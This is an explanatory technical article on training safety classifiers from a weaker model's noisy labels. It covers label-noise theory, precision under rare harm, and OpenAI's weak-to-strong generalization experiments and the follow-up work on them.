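# Training Safety Classifiers on Noisy Labels from a Weaker Model

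## Harmful-content classifiers and imperfect labels

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels a prompt or a reply as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots, search engines and social networks rely on these classifiers because their services handle far more text than people could read. Training a classifier requires many labelled examples, and another model now often supplies the labels. That model makes mistakes, so the classifier learns from wrong labels as well as correct ones. Researchers have therefore asked whether a classifier can become more accurate than the model that labelled its training data, and which training methods help. Most of their experiments concern tasks other than detecting harm.

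### What a safety classifier does

Many guard models are small language models, a design that goes back to Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), Llama Guard takes a list of harm categories and the text to check, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" plus the categories that the text violates. The text may be a user's prompt, with or without the assistant's reply. Alibaba's Qwen Team, in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), added a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. The team also built a version that checks a reply token by token (a token is a word or part of one) as the assistant produces it. The verdict is usually based on a probability, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system treats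 the text as harmful.

A guard can check the prompts going into the main model, the responses coming out, or both. The guard in Astroware AI's *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checks each prompt before the assistant sees it, and the application then allows the prompt, blocks it, logs it or sends it for review. Larger systems combine several checks. For biology and self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company runs small, fast classifiers with high recall (they miss little) on all content, and a slower reasoning model then examines what they flag. Safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computation in some of OpenAI's product launches, which largely explains why the company still uses the small classifiers. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels sometimes performs better than a reasoning model that works directly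 from the written policy.

### Why models make the labels

A conventional classifier learns a moderation policy only from thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe, so a new policy requires new labels and another round of training. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky has about 3,000 words and Meta's has about 26,000. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) proposed giving much of this work to a language model. GPT-4 would read the policy and label examples, experts would examine the cases where they disagreed with its labels, and revising the policy would take hours instead of months. As an optional last step, developers could train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels.

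Volume is another reason. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google filter that looks for advertisements that become offensive next to a particular search query. The advertising system handles about 100 billion pairs of query and advertisement a day. Offensive pairs are so rare that human raters lose focus and become inconsistent, and reliable labels are expensive. Google's engineers used their human labels on a large Gemini model, then trained the small production filter only on that model's output.

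Some harms also take expert knowledge to recognize. To train *ExpGuard*, a guard model for finance, medicine and law, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three commercial language models assign each training example to a harm category and kept the example only if at least two agreed. They describe this as much cheaper than hiring specialists to build a dataset of that size, though they did hire experts to label the test set.

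Human moderation costs money and can also distress the moderators. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* records that moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and may make thousands in a shift. The material includes violence and sexual abuse. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* that moderators report anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

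These reasons don't make the labels correct. The Qwen Team pooled the votes of several large models and got safety labels that matched human ones well, with an F1 score (explained below) above 0.9, but still listed annotation noise as a problem with its training data.

### Teachers, students and the performance gap

The teacher is the model that produces the training labels, and the student is the model trained on them. In the Google, Qwen and ExpGuard cases, the teachers were large models and the students were smaller, so developers mainly wanted to lose as little of the teacher's accuracy as possible. A weak teacher is less capable than its student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gave the first large demonstration that students can outperform weak teachers. Results from training on a stronger model's labels do not necessarily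 apply to training on a weaker model's labels, or the reverse.

A teacher's label can be hard or soft. A hard label is either "harmful" or "harmless". A soft label is a probability, such as 0.8 that the prompt is harmful, so it preserves some of the teacher's uncertainty. Developers can also get soft labels by averaging the outputs of several models.

Training usually means lowering a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the label puts the probability of harm at *q* and the student puts it at *p*. The loss on that example is

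L = −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For a hard label, *q* is simply 1 or 0. Now take a harmful prompt that the teacher has wrongly marked harmless, so that *q* = 0. A student that correctly gives it a 0.99 probability of harm incurs a loss of about 4.6. If it gave 0.01 instead, and so repeated the teacher's mistake, the loss would be about 0.01. Training shifts the student's internal weights towards lower loss, and on this example that means towards the error. (A guard that writes out its verdict as text, as HaloGuard does, uses the same loss, added up over the tokens of the label.)

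Regularisation is any constraint on training that keeps the student from fitting its labels too closely, such as stopping early or penalising large weights.

To find out whether the student has improved on its teacher, researchers score both against the ground truth, meaning the correct labels. They also train a second copy of the student on ground truth, and its score is the ceiling. Burns and colleagues combine the three scores into the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

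PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, then PGR is 10/20, or 0.5, which means the student has closed half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its teacher, and a negative PGR means it does worse. PGR needs to be read alongside the raw scores because a small gap inflates it. If the teacher scores 70% and the ceiling is 72%, a student that scores 71% also has a PGR of 0.5.

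Ground truth is harder to establish for harm than for chess puzzles, because it depends on people applying a policy, and people apply it differently. Majumdar and colleagues had two researchers label each of 4,000 Bluesky posts and a third settle the disagreements. The first two agreed well but not perfectly, even though they were working carefully on a fixed set of posts. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81.

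### Three kinds of label error

Two teachers with the same error rate can make very different mistakes. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) describes three standard models of how a true label *y* becomes a wrong one.

With **random flips**, every label has the same chance δ of being wrong. For example, a fault in an annotation tool might reverse 5% of verdicts at random. A request for bomb-making instructions would then be as likely to be mislabeled as a request for a cake recipe, and the text of a request wouldn't help predict whether its label is wrong.

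**Flips whose rate depends on the true class.** A harmful example gets the label "harmless" with probability ρ₊, and a harmless one gets the label "harmful" with probability ρ₋. For example, a teacher might miss only 2% of harmful prompts but wrongly flag 15% of harmless ones, with its errors random within each class.

Astroware found a similar asymmetry when it reviewed 1,420 apparent errors of its HaloGuard models on public English tests. Among prompts labelled harmful that the model classified as safe, the company judged the test label wrong 77% of the time. Among prompts labelled safe that the model classified as harmful, the figure was 3%. Astroware attributes the difference to annotators choosing "harmful" when in doubt. The finding is weakened by the company's use of its own rules to judge the labels and by its looking only at cases where its model had been marked wrong. The label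 errors also seem to have depended on content as well as class, clustering on humour and hyperbole. The mislabelled prompts included jokes about men and a request for a plan for world domination.

**Flips that depend on the input.** Here the two rates are functions of the example, ρ₊(*x*) and ρ₋(*x*). Choi and colleagues give an example from finance, where a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk. A user who asks how to hide large haircuts in a valuation is asking for help with misrepresentation, but a general-purpose model may not have learned the term and may label the request harmless. It will probably make the same mistake on similar requests.

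Theoretical work often assumes a limit on input-dependent label errors. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), for instance, requires the two error rates, ρ₊(*x*) and ρ₋(*x*), to sum to less than 1 for every input, so that a label always carries some information about the truth. A teacher that misses every harmful request phrased in trading jargon violates this condition for those requests, because its miss rate, ρ₊(*x*), is 1.

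Random noise consists of errors that no one could predict from the input, while structured error follows a pattern in the input that a student can learn. Class-dependent flips fall between the two, because one can infer the class from the text, and therefore the error rate, but not which labels are wrong. The difference matters because Burns and colleagues found in early experiments that students improve more on their teachers when the teachers' errors are hard to imitate.

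### Measuring a classifier when harm is rare

Four measures recur in work on safety classifiers. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

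The smaller HaloGuard model averages 90.5% recall and a 4.3% false-positive rate over seven public tests. Accuracy alone is a poor guide when harmful content is rare. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

Recall and the false-positive rate each concern one class only, so they do not depend on how common harm is. Precision does. If π is the harmful share of traffic, then, in the form that *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses with slightly different terms,

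precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Take a classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, which sounds respectable, and run it on 100,000 prompts of which 1% are harmful. It catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful prompts. It also flags 2% of the 99,000 harmless ones, which is 1,980. Of 2,880 flags in all, about 31% are correct. The same classifier looks excellent on a balanced test and nearly useless where harm is rarer still:

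| Harmful share of traffic | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% | 0.87 |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% | 0.08 |

Cutting false alarms improves precision more than catching the last few harmful items does. At the same 1% share of harmful items, raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase precision to only about 34%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would increase it to 47.6%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) includes the same 47.6% figure in a worked example.

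Results on real traffic resemble the lower rows of the table. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts unsafe. On all 1,000, Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, had a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.60. Its F1 was 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already flagged, most of which were unsafe. Harder posts may explain some of the difference, and 27 unsafe posts are few to measure recall on, but the rarity of unsafe posts in the random sample would by itself lower F1 considerably. Bluesky's own moderation service had a precision of 1.00 on the random posts but a recall of only 0.12.

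The same arithmetic applies to training labels as to a deployed classifier's verdicts. If a teacher with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate labels raw traffic that is 1% harmful, more than two-thirds of its "harmful" labels will be wrong. This is one reason to look for harmful examples before training, as Google's engineers did by searching for advertisements similar to known offensive ones. It is also a reason to interpret experiments on weak teachers cautiously. Burns and colleagues, for example, roughly balanced the two classes in their language tasks and measured accuracy, so a developer cannot infer from a good PGR there how many flags on live traffic would be correct.

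A student model that fits a flawed teacher's labels perfectly copies every mistake in them, so it ends up exactly as good as its teacher by any measure. The student can do better only if it fails to fit some of the labels and most of those labels are wrong.

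## OpenAI's 2023 test of large models trained on small models' labels

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody could test this directly, so they used small models in place of the human supervisors and large models in place of the more capable systems. Much of the later work on weak teachers reuses this method. The team hoped that such research would lead to better safety classifiers, among other things, but it did not test a classifier of harmful content.

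### How the experiment worked

For each task, the team split the labelled data in half. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on the first half with the correct labels. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task.) The teacher then labelled the second half, and the team fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels alone. To estimate the ceiling on the student's performance, they fine-tuned a second copy of the larger model on correct labels. They scored all three models on separate test data.

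All the models came from one family, with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. They had only been pretrained, so they had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. GPT-4, the largest, took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The team set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing its methods, which makes it less likely that the methods work only on the cases they were tuned on.

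The language tasks came from 22 public datasets, which the team converted into yes-or-no questions. For example, the model judges whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, or whether an excuse for not doing something is valid. In the chess task, the model had to find the best next move in a puzzle. The third task used OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT's reward models. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot.

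| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | ChatGPT preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's label | Probability of "yes" | A single move | Probability that the second reply is better |
| Passes through the training data | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | Yes, by weak labels | No | No |
| PGR | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | Near 0 to above 40% | About 10% |
| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls | Roughly constant |

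### Results by task

Students beat their teachers in almost every combination of task and model size. The language tasks gave the best results. Even when the teacher was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute, the student recovered more than 20% of the gap, and PGR rose with the size of either model. Burns and colleagues summarise the result for GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, as "about half" of the gap. That is somewhat generous to the most extreme pairing, the smallest teacher with the largest student, where the median PGR was about 25%. (Adding the confidence loss, which rewards a student for trusting its own predictions, raised that figure to nearly 80%.)

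EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, later repeated the language experiment with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student beat the teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. So the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models.

The results on chess puzzles were less encouraging. Students of the smallest teachers barely outperformed them, and for any given teacher, PGR fell as the student grew. Some large students of very weak teachers did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. The pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, so these models could already solve many puzzles, and training on weak labels reduced that ability.

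PGR on chess could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, so Burns and colleagues tried replacing one large step with several small ones. The smallest model labelled puzzles for the first of two intermediate-sized models, which labelled new puzzles for the second, which then did the same for the final student. This raised PGR, most of all for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had previously levelled off. The same method brought only small gains on language tasks and none on preferences, probably because PGR on those tasks did not fall as the size gap widened.

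The preference results were the weakest. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller. Accuracy on this task ranged from about 60% to 72%, including for models trained on the human labels, so recovering 10% of the gap raised accuracy by roughly one percentage point at most. Gaps of this size seem to be normal for preference data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which trains reward models on public datasets, the ceiling is about 2 to 10 points above the teacher.

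This result matters for harm detection because harm labels record human judgement, as preference labels do and chess solutions don't. If weak labels work poorly wherever the truth depends on judgement, the figures from the language tasks overstate how well they would work for safety classifiers. But the comparison with preferences is inexact, because a safety classifier usually judges one text under a written policy, a task that looks more like the yes-or-no language tasks than like a choice between two replies.

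Four of the 22 language datasets concern ethics, and their results might have shown whether judgement itself is the difficulty. But Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names with numbers in their charts for confidentiality, so readers cannot identify those results. EleutherAI's replication doesn't settle the question either, because the teacher, student and ceiling models all scored almost perfectly on three of the ethics datasets.

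### Could the students have seen the answers before?

GPT-4's pretraining data very likely contained questions similar to those in the language tasks, along with human-written answers. A student model might outperform its teacher partly by recalling those answers. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage and acknowledge that it could make their results too optimistic.

OpenAI ran one test on images. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection with 56.6% accuracy. The students used DINO, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels. OpenAI kept DINO's internal features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of them, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images. With the larger DINO model, the student reached 64.2% accuracy, against a ceiling of 74.9% when trained on correct labels, and so recovered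 41.5% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. With a smaller DINO model, the student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, recovering 57.8% of the gap.

DINO's training included no object names, so the students could not have been recalling human answers. This shows that a student can beat its teacher without leakage. Leakage may still account for part of the gain on the language tasks, but we can't tell how much from this result. This may not be much of a problem for someone building a safety classifier, because people have written at length about most kinds of harm, and a student can benefit from all of that writing.

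### Overfitting to the teacher

Training on weak labels for too long can reduce a student's accuracy. With unlimited data, a student that simply minimised its loss would eventually reproduce its teacher exactly. Real training stops far short of that, but Burns and colleagues saw students begin to drift toward their teachers within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the epoch ended. When the two were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

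In ordinary overfitting, a model sees the same examples repeatedly until it memorises them. Here the student saw each example at most once. It was instead learning the pattern behind the teacher's labels, including the errors, and applying that pattern to new examples. A guard model might first learn to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in general, and only later learn to copy its teacher's error of letting through harmful requests phrased in trading jargon.

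Theoretical work has since found the same window in simpler models. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses networks in which only the last layer learns. If training stops too early, the student has not yet learned the target and its error is large, however good the teacher. At the right moment, the student's error is on the order of the square of the teacher's, so a teacher error of 0.1 would correspond to roughly 0.01. With further training the advantage shrinks, until the student's error is of the same order as the teacher's.

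Training can be stopped before accuracy falls, but only if one knows when that will happen. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared stopping at the end of training, at the point where the student best matched the weak labels on held-out examples, and at the point where its accuracy on ground truth was highest. Compared with training to the end, stopping by ground truth raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, while stopping by weak labels raised it by only about 5. On the preference task, stopping by ground truth added around 5 points.

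Burns and colleagues describe using ground truth to decide when to stop training as cheating. It requires correct labels, which a developer who relies on a weak teacher has few of. They also chose the stopping point using the same test data on which they reported accuracy, which slightly inflates the result because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Weak labels are a poor substitute for ground truth because they contain the errors that the student should avoid. A student that starts to copy those errors will match the weak labels better, even as its real accuracy falls.

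As a compromise, people can check a small set of examples that is used only to decide when to stop training. EleutherAI argues that a trusted validation set is necessary anyway, because weak-to-strong training works on some tasks and not on others, and someone has to verify that it has worked. People can usually supply such a set for harm detection. But harm is rare, so a random sample the size of Majumdar and colleagues' would contain too few unsafe posts to identify the best point to stop. A developer would need to search for harmful examples to include, and the set would then no longer resemble ordinary traffic.

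### How often students copy mistakes

Accuracy alone does not reveal how much a student imitates its teacher, so Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test examples on which the two give the same answer. A little algebra shows how agreement relates to accuracy. Let *a* be the teacher's accuracy, *c* the share of the teacher's correct answers that the student repeats, and *m* the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. With only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong teacher must be right, so

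student accuracy = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *m*)

Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time, and the student repeats 95% of the teacher's correct answers and 60% of its mistakes. The student's accuracy is then 66.5% + 12% = 78.5%, because it corrects the teacher's mistakes on 12% of examples and introduces new ones on 3.5%. If it repeated only 40% of the teacher's mistakes, its accuracy would be 84.5%.

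In the first case, student and teacher agree on 84.5% of examples (66.5% + 18%). A perfect student would agree with this teacher only 70% of the time, since that is how often the teacher is right. Agreement above the teacher's accuracy is therefore a sign that the student has copied mistakes. Burns and colleagues found such agreement with plain fine-tuning on all three kinds of task and at all model sizes, even among the successful students.

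Larger students agreed with their teacher less often, most clearly on the examples it had labeled incorrectly. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity and should find it easier to fit any set of labels, including wrong ones. The pattern also appeared without early stopping, so early stopping was not the cause. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when the training data is limited. That condition matters for guard models because a teacher can label millions of prompts at little cost, and a student that sees far more examples of its teacher's errors may learn them much better than these students did.

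### What the student already knows

Burns and colleagues attribute the students' success to pretraining. A large model has already learned much about what makes an answer correct or a sentence positive, so the weak labels only have to indicate which of these distinctions the task requires. The student has had no particular reason to learn about the limitations that cause the teacher's mistakes. In EleutherAI's Bayesian version of this idea, the training data favours the teacher's imperfect rule, but the student starts with a strong prior in favour of the truth. More data gradually outweighs the prior, which would explain why long training does harm.

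Several experiments support this account. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues gave models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Small models did badly, but on many tasks the largest models did about as well as they did after fine-tuning on ground truth. Five examples can't teach a model much about science or ethics, so the largest models must already have had most of the necessary knowledge.

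OpenAI also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to test how directly the large model represented the right answers. Probes trained on ground truth reached 72% accuracy on the original large model, whereas fine-tuning the whole model on ground truth reached 82%. When OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on ground truth, the probe reached 78% and was noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned model's own output. Training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations. A developer with a modest number of clean labels might be able to use this by fine-tuning on weak labels and then refitting only the last layer on the clean ones.

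The same account may also explain why preferences were so hard to learn, since a model trained to predict text may have no existing representation of which reply a ChatGPT user would prefer. Burns and colleagues tested this by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, including both good and bad replies, without showing it which ones people had preferred. PGR rose by 10 to 20 points, even when measured against a ceiling that had received the same extra training. With early stopping based on ground-truth labels as well, PGR reached 30 to 40%. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the extra text may have leaked a little information about what a good reply looks like.

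The most direct test, by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, varied the amount of pretraining by using 154 saved versions of one open model and 317 of another, taken at successive points in pretraining. They trained each version on a smaller model's labels for two sets of preference data, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. This makes their study closer to harm detection than anything in OpenAI's. The earliest versions did not outperform the smaller model. Later versions did, but with further pretraining their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated.

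Yao and colleagues also report that a linear probe's accuracy on a given version predicts how well that version will do as a student, with an R² of about 0.90 for one model on the harmlessness data. This is unsurprising, because their students were also linear classifiers on top of fixed activations, and a probe of the same activations should give similar results.

Prior knowledge probably does not fully explain why a student can outperform its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that the teacher has been fine-tuned on correct labels and may know things about the task that the student does not. A student with 60% accuracy could then learn from a 70% teacher and reach 75% by combining what both know. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other mechanisms that theorists have proposed: greater capacity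 in the student, stronger regularisation and early stopping. In mathematical models, these can produce a gain without any pretraining. They are compatible with the prior-knowledge explanation, and more than one may operate in the same student.

### Students that imitate better

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that if students succeed because they are bad at copying their teachers, students that copy better should do worse. Their students had little exposure to small language models' errors, whereas future models will have been trained on vast amounts of human writing and may predict human errors very well. Such a model, trained on human labels, might learn to answer as a person would, mistakes included, even where it could do better. In that case, the 2023 results would overstate what human supervision can achieve.

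The researchers also tested an extreme case in which every prompt included a sentence stating the teacher's label, so the student could simply copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. A real guard model doesn't receive its teacher's label with the text, but it may learn to copy the teacher's mistakes almost as easily if they depend on a feature that is easy to detect, such as the length of a prompt or the presence of a particular word.

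## Label sets with equal error rates and different error patterns

Statisticians have studied wrong training labels since the 1960s, and their results explain why two equally accurate teachers can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues found the same effect in language models when they compared label sets with the same error rate but different error patterns.

### How a teacher's error rates move the student's threshold

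Let *p* be the probability that an item is truly harmful, given its text. It is close to 0 or 1 for clear cases and near one half for borderline ones. Suppose the teacher misses a share *m* of harmful items and wrongly flags a share *a* of harmless ones, with its errors random within each class. An item can get the label "harmful" because it is harmful and the teacher catches it, or because it is harmless and the teacher flags it by mistake. The probability of a "harmful" label is the sum of the two:

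*q* = (1 − *m*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)

With enough data, a flexible student learns *q*. If it flags every item for which *q* is above one half, then in terms of true harm it flags when

*p* > (1/2 − *a*) / (1 − *m* − *a*)

provided that *m* and *a* sum to less than 1. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived this threshold for constant error rates. The formula for *q* also holds when the rates vary from one input to the next, as Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan showed in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016).

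A student trained on correct labels would have a threshold of one half, which gives the fewest errors. If *m* and *a* are equal and below 50%, the threshold stays at one half. (Natarajan and colleagues trace this random-flip model to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988.) Unequal rates move it. The four teachers below all mislabel 20% of a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items:

| Misses (*m*) | False flags (*a*) | Student's threshold for *p* |
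|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 35% | 5% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 35% | 0.25 |

The second student lets through items that have a 50% to 75% chance of being harmful, but it still gets the clear cases right. Its teacher labels plainly harmful items "harmful" 65% of the time. Because this is more than half, the student flags all such items, including the 35% its teacher missed. The student does better than its teacher on these items by averaging over many labels, without any prior knowledge of harm.

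By the same reasoning, wrong "harmful" labels can be less of a problem than their share suggests when harm is rare. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a teacher with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate is wrong about most of the items it labels "harmful". But if its false positives are random, any one harmless item has only a 2% chance of being mislabeled, and the student's threshold would be about 0.55, close to ideal.

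Once the teacher misses half of all harmful items, however, the threshold reaches 1 and the student flags nothing. Bluesky's moderation service had a recall of 0.12 and no false flags on random posts, so a student trained on its labels would flag nothing if the service's misses were random. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) equates this one-sided case with learning from positive and unlabelled examples, because a "harmless" label from such a teacher means little more than that the teacher did not flag the item.

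A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. At *p* = 1/2, *q* equals (1 − *m* + *a*)/2, so the student should flag above that value instead of one half. For the teacher with 35% misses and 5% false flags, this threshold is 0.35. Natarajan and colleagues get the same effect by weighting the training loss. In this example, an error on a "harmful" label would get a weight of 0.65 and an error on a "harmless" label a weight of 0.35. If the rates are unknown, they tune the weight on held-out data.

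Equal flips are a problem if the developer wants a threshold other than one half. Suppose the developer wants to flag any input with at least a 20% chance of being harmful. A formula from Menon and colleagues gives a matching threshold for *q* of 0.26 on inputs where 10% of labels flip and 0.38 on inputs where 30% do. With the threshold left at 0.2, the classifier would flag every input in the second group, because even a certainly harmless one has a 30% chance of being labeled "harmful". For similar reasons, the accuracy guarantee does not extend to F1, the measure reported in most work on guard models.

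### What "enough data" hides

All of this assumes that the student learns *q* exactly, which random flips make harder. Menon and colleagues bound the student's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible classifier. When 10% of labels are flipped at random, the student's excess error on ground truth is at most 1.25 times its excess error on the noisy labels. When 40% are flipped, it is at most 5 times.

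The effect of label errors also depends on the type of model. In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) randomly flipped 30% of the labels in a simulated problem where 10% of items belonged to the rarer class. As the training data grew, two flexible methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, came close to the lowest possible error of 7%. Linear discriminant analysis, a simpler method, did not, although it had been the best of the three on clean labels. They also proved that this method almost never recovers from random flips unless the two classes are equally common. Harmful content is much rarer than 10%, so developers shouldn't assume that more data will let every classifier overcome random label errors.

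A student can benefit from averaging even when it is no larger than its teacher. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, trained a teacher on randomly flipped labels and then a student of the same design on the teacher's predictions. For logistic regression, they derived a range of flip rates for which the student is more accurate than the teacher.

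### Errors that more data cannot remove

Suppose the teacher's errors depend on the input. Say requests in trading jargon make up 10% of the items and the teacher mislabels 40% of them, with nothing else in the text to indicate which. Most of the labels on these requests are right, so a student with enough data learns to judge them all correctly. If the teacher mislabels 60%, the student learns to misjudge them all. The teacher's errors on jargon then affect 6% of all items and the student's affect 10%, so learning the labels well has made the student worse than its teacher.

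Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turn this into a general bound. They measure how much the labels reveal about an input by the ratio (*q* − 1/2)/(*p* − 1/2), which they set to zero wherever the likelier label is the wrong one. Let ε be the share of inputs on which this ratio is no higher than some level κ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the student's excess error is at most

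ε + (1/κ) × √(*V*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of labels and *V* measures how flexible the student is. More labels shrink the second term but leave ε as it was. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can do much better than this. The condition "only from the noisy labels" matters, because a pretrained student also has what it learned before. That knowledge is its one chance of getting the trading jargon right when most of the labels on it are wrong.

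Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, trained a small neural network on artificial data with up to ten classes and varied how many labels were wrong and which examples had them. With uniformly random flips, accuracy held up until 50% of the labels were wrong for two classes, or 90% for ten, and then collapsed. When they flipped the labels of the clearest examples, those furthest from any class boundary, accuracy dropped significantly with only 10 or 20% of the labels wrong. Two standard methods for coping with noisy labels helped at 10%. At higher rates, one had little effect and the other did worse than no correction.

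The error pattern made less difference in Oyen and colleagues' tests on photographs. With 20% of labels wrong on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, input-dependent and class-dependent errors gave accuracies within two percentage points for every method. But they flipped labels according to how much an image resembled a neighbouring class, which is a milder pattern than errors on the clearest examples. A guard model's teacher could produce either pattern. It might mislabel borderline cases such as dark jokes, or it might label a plainly harmful request safe with high confidence because it doesn't recognise a term.

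Whether an error counts as random also depends on the student. A model that always gives the same verdict on the same text makes no random errors in the strict sense. Its errors are random only to a student that cannot predict which texts the model gets wrong. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) build on this point in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their theory, a strong student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere.

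### A linear test on science questions

Burns and colleagues tested this idea in a setting where they knew which errors the student could copy. They ran questions from SciQ, a science dataset, through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. Every teacher and student was a logistic regression on those numbers. A teacher could use only the first *k* numbers, while its student could use more, so the student could reproduce any of its teacher's predictions by ignoring the extra numbers. They trained the teachers on 10,000 questions with correct answers, then used them to assign hard labels to the other 13,000.

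The students barely improved on these teachers. The students agreed with the teachers far more often than the teachers were right, which means the students had copied mistakes. Agreement fell short of 100%, probably because the data was finite and training lightly penalized large weights.

For comparison, the team randomly flipped enough correct answers to match each teacher's accuracy. Students trained on these labels were clearly more accurate than the labels themselves. This is good evidence that the pattern of errors made the difference, because the questions, the activations and the number of wrong labels were the same. The students' prior knowledge cannot explain the difference, since both groups used the same pretrained model.

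In a third version, the labels contained both kinds of error. The team took the teacher that used 300 of the numbers and randomly flipped various shares of its labels. A student that used all the numbers came close to the original teacher's accuracy. The threshold formula predicts this result if the teacher's original labels are treated as the truth. Random flips at equal rates in both classes don't move the threshold, so the student recovers the teacher's original labels, including the mistakes.

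This version may be the most realistic for a developer, since a guard model's labels could easily combine a blind spot with some random inconsistency. The student would then outperform the labels and show a positive PGR, but all of the gain would come from removing the inconsistency, and the blind spot would remain.

The experiment is small, with one dataset and linear models only. Full fine-tuning gives a student many more ways to depart from its teacher.

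### Six label sets with one error rate

The second experiment used fine-tuned language models and several of the language datasets. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues took a weak model's labels and built five artificial label sets with the same error rate by flipping correct labels.

| Label set | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak model | The ones a small fine-tuned model gets wrong |
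| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompts | Those of the longest prompts, counted in characters |
| Shortest prompts | Those of the shortest prompts |
| Ceiling model unsure | Those of the items on which the ceiling model is least confident |
| Ceiling model sure | Those of the items that the ceiling model gets right most confidently |

PGR varied widely between label sets that a developer could not have told apart by accuracy alone. How much the confidence loss helped also depended on the error pattern. Students generalised well from some patterns, including random flips.

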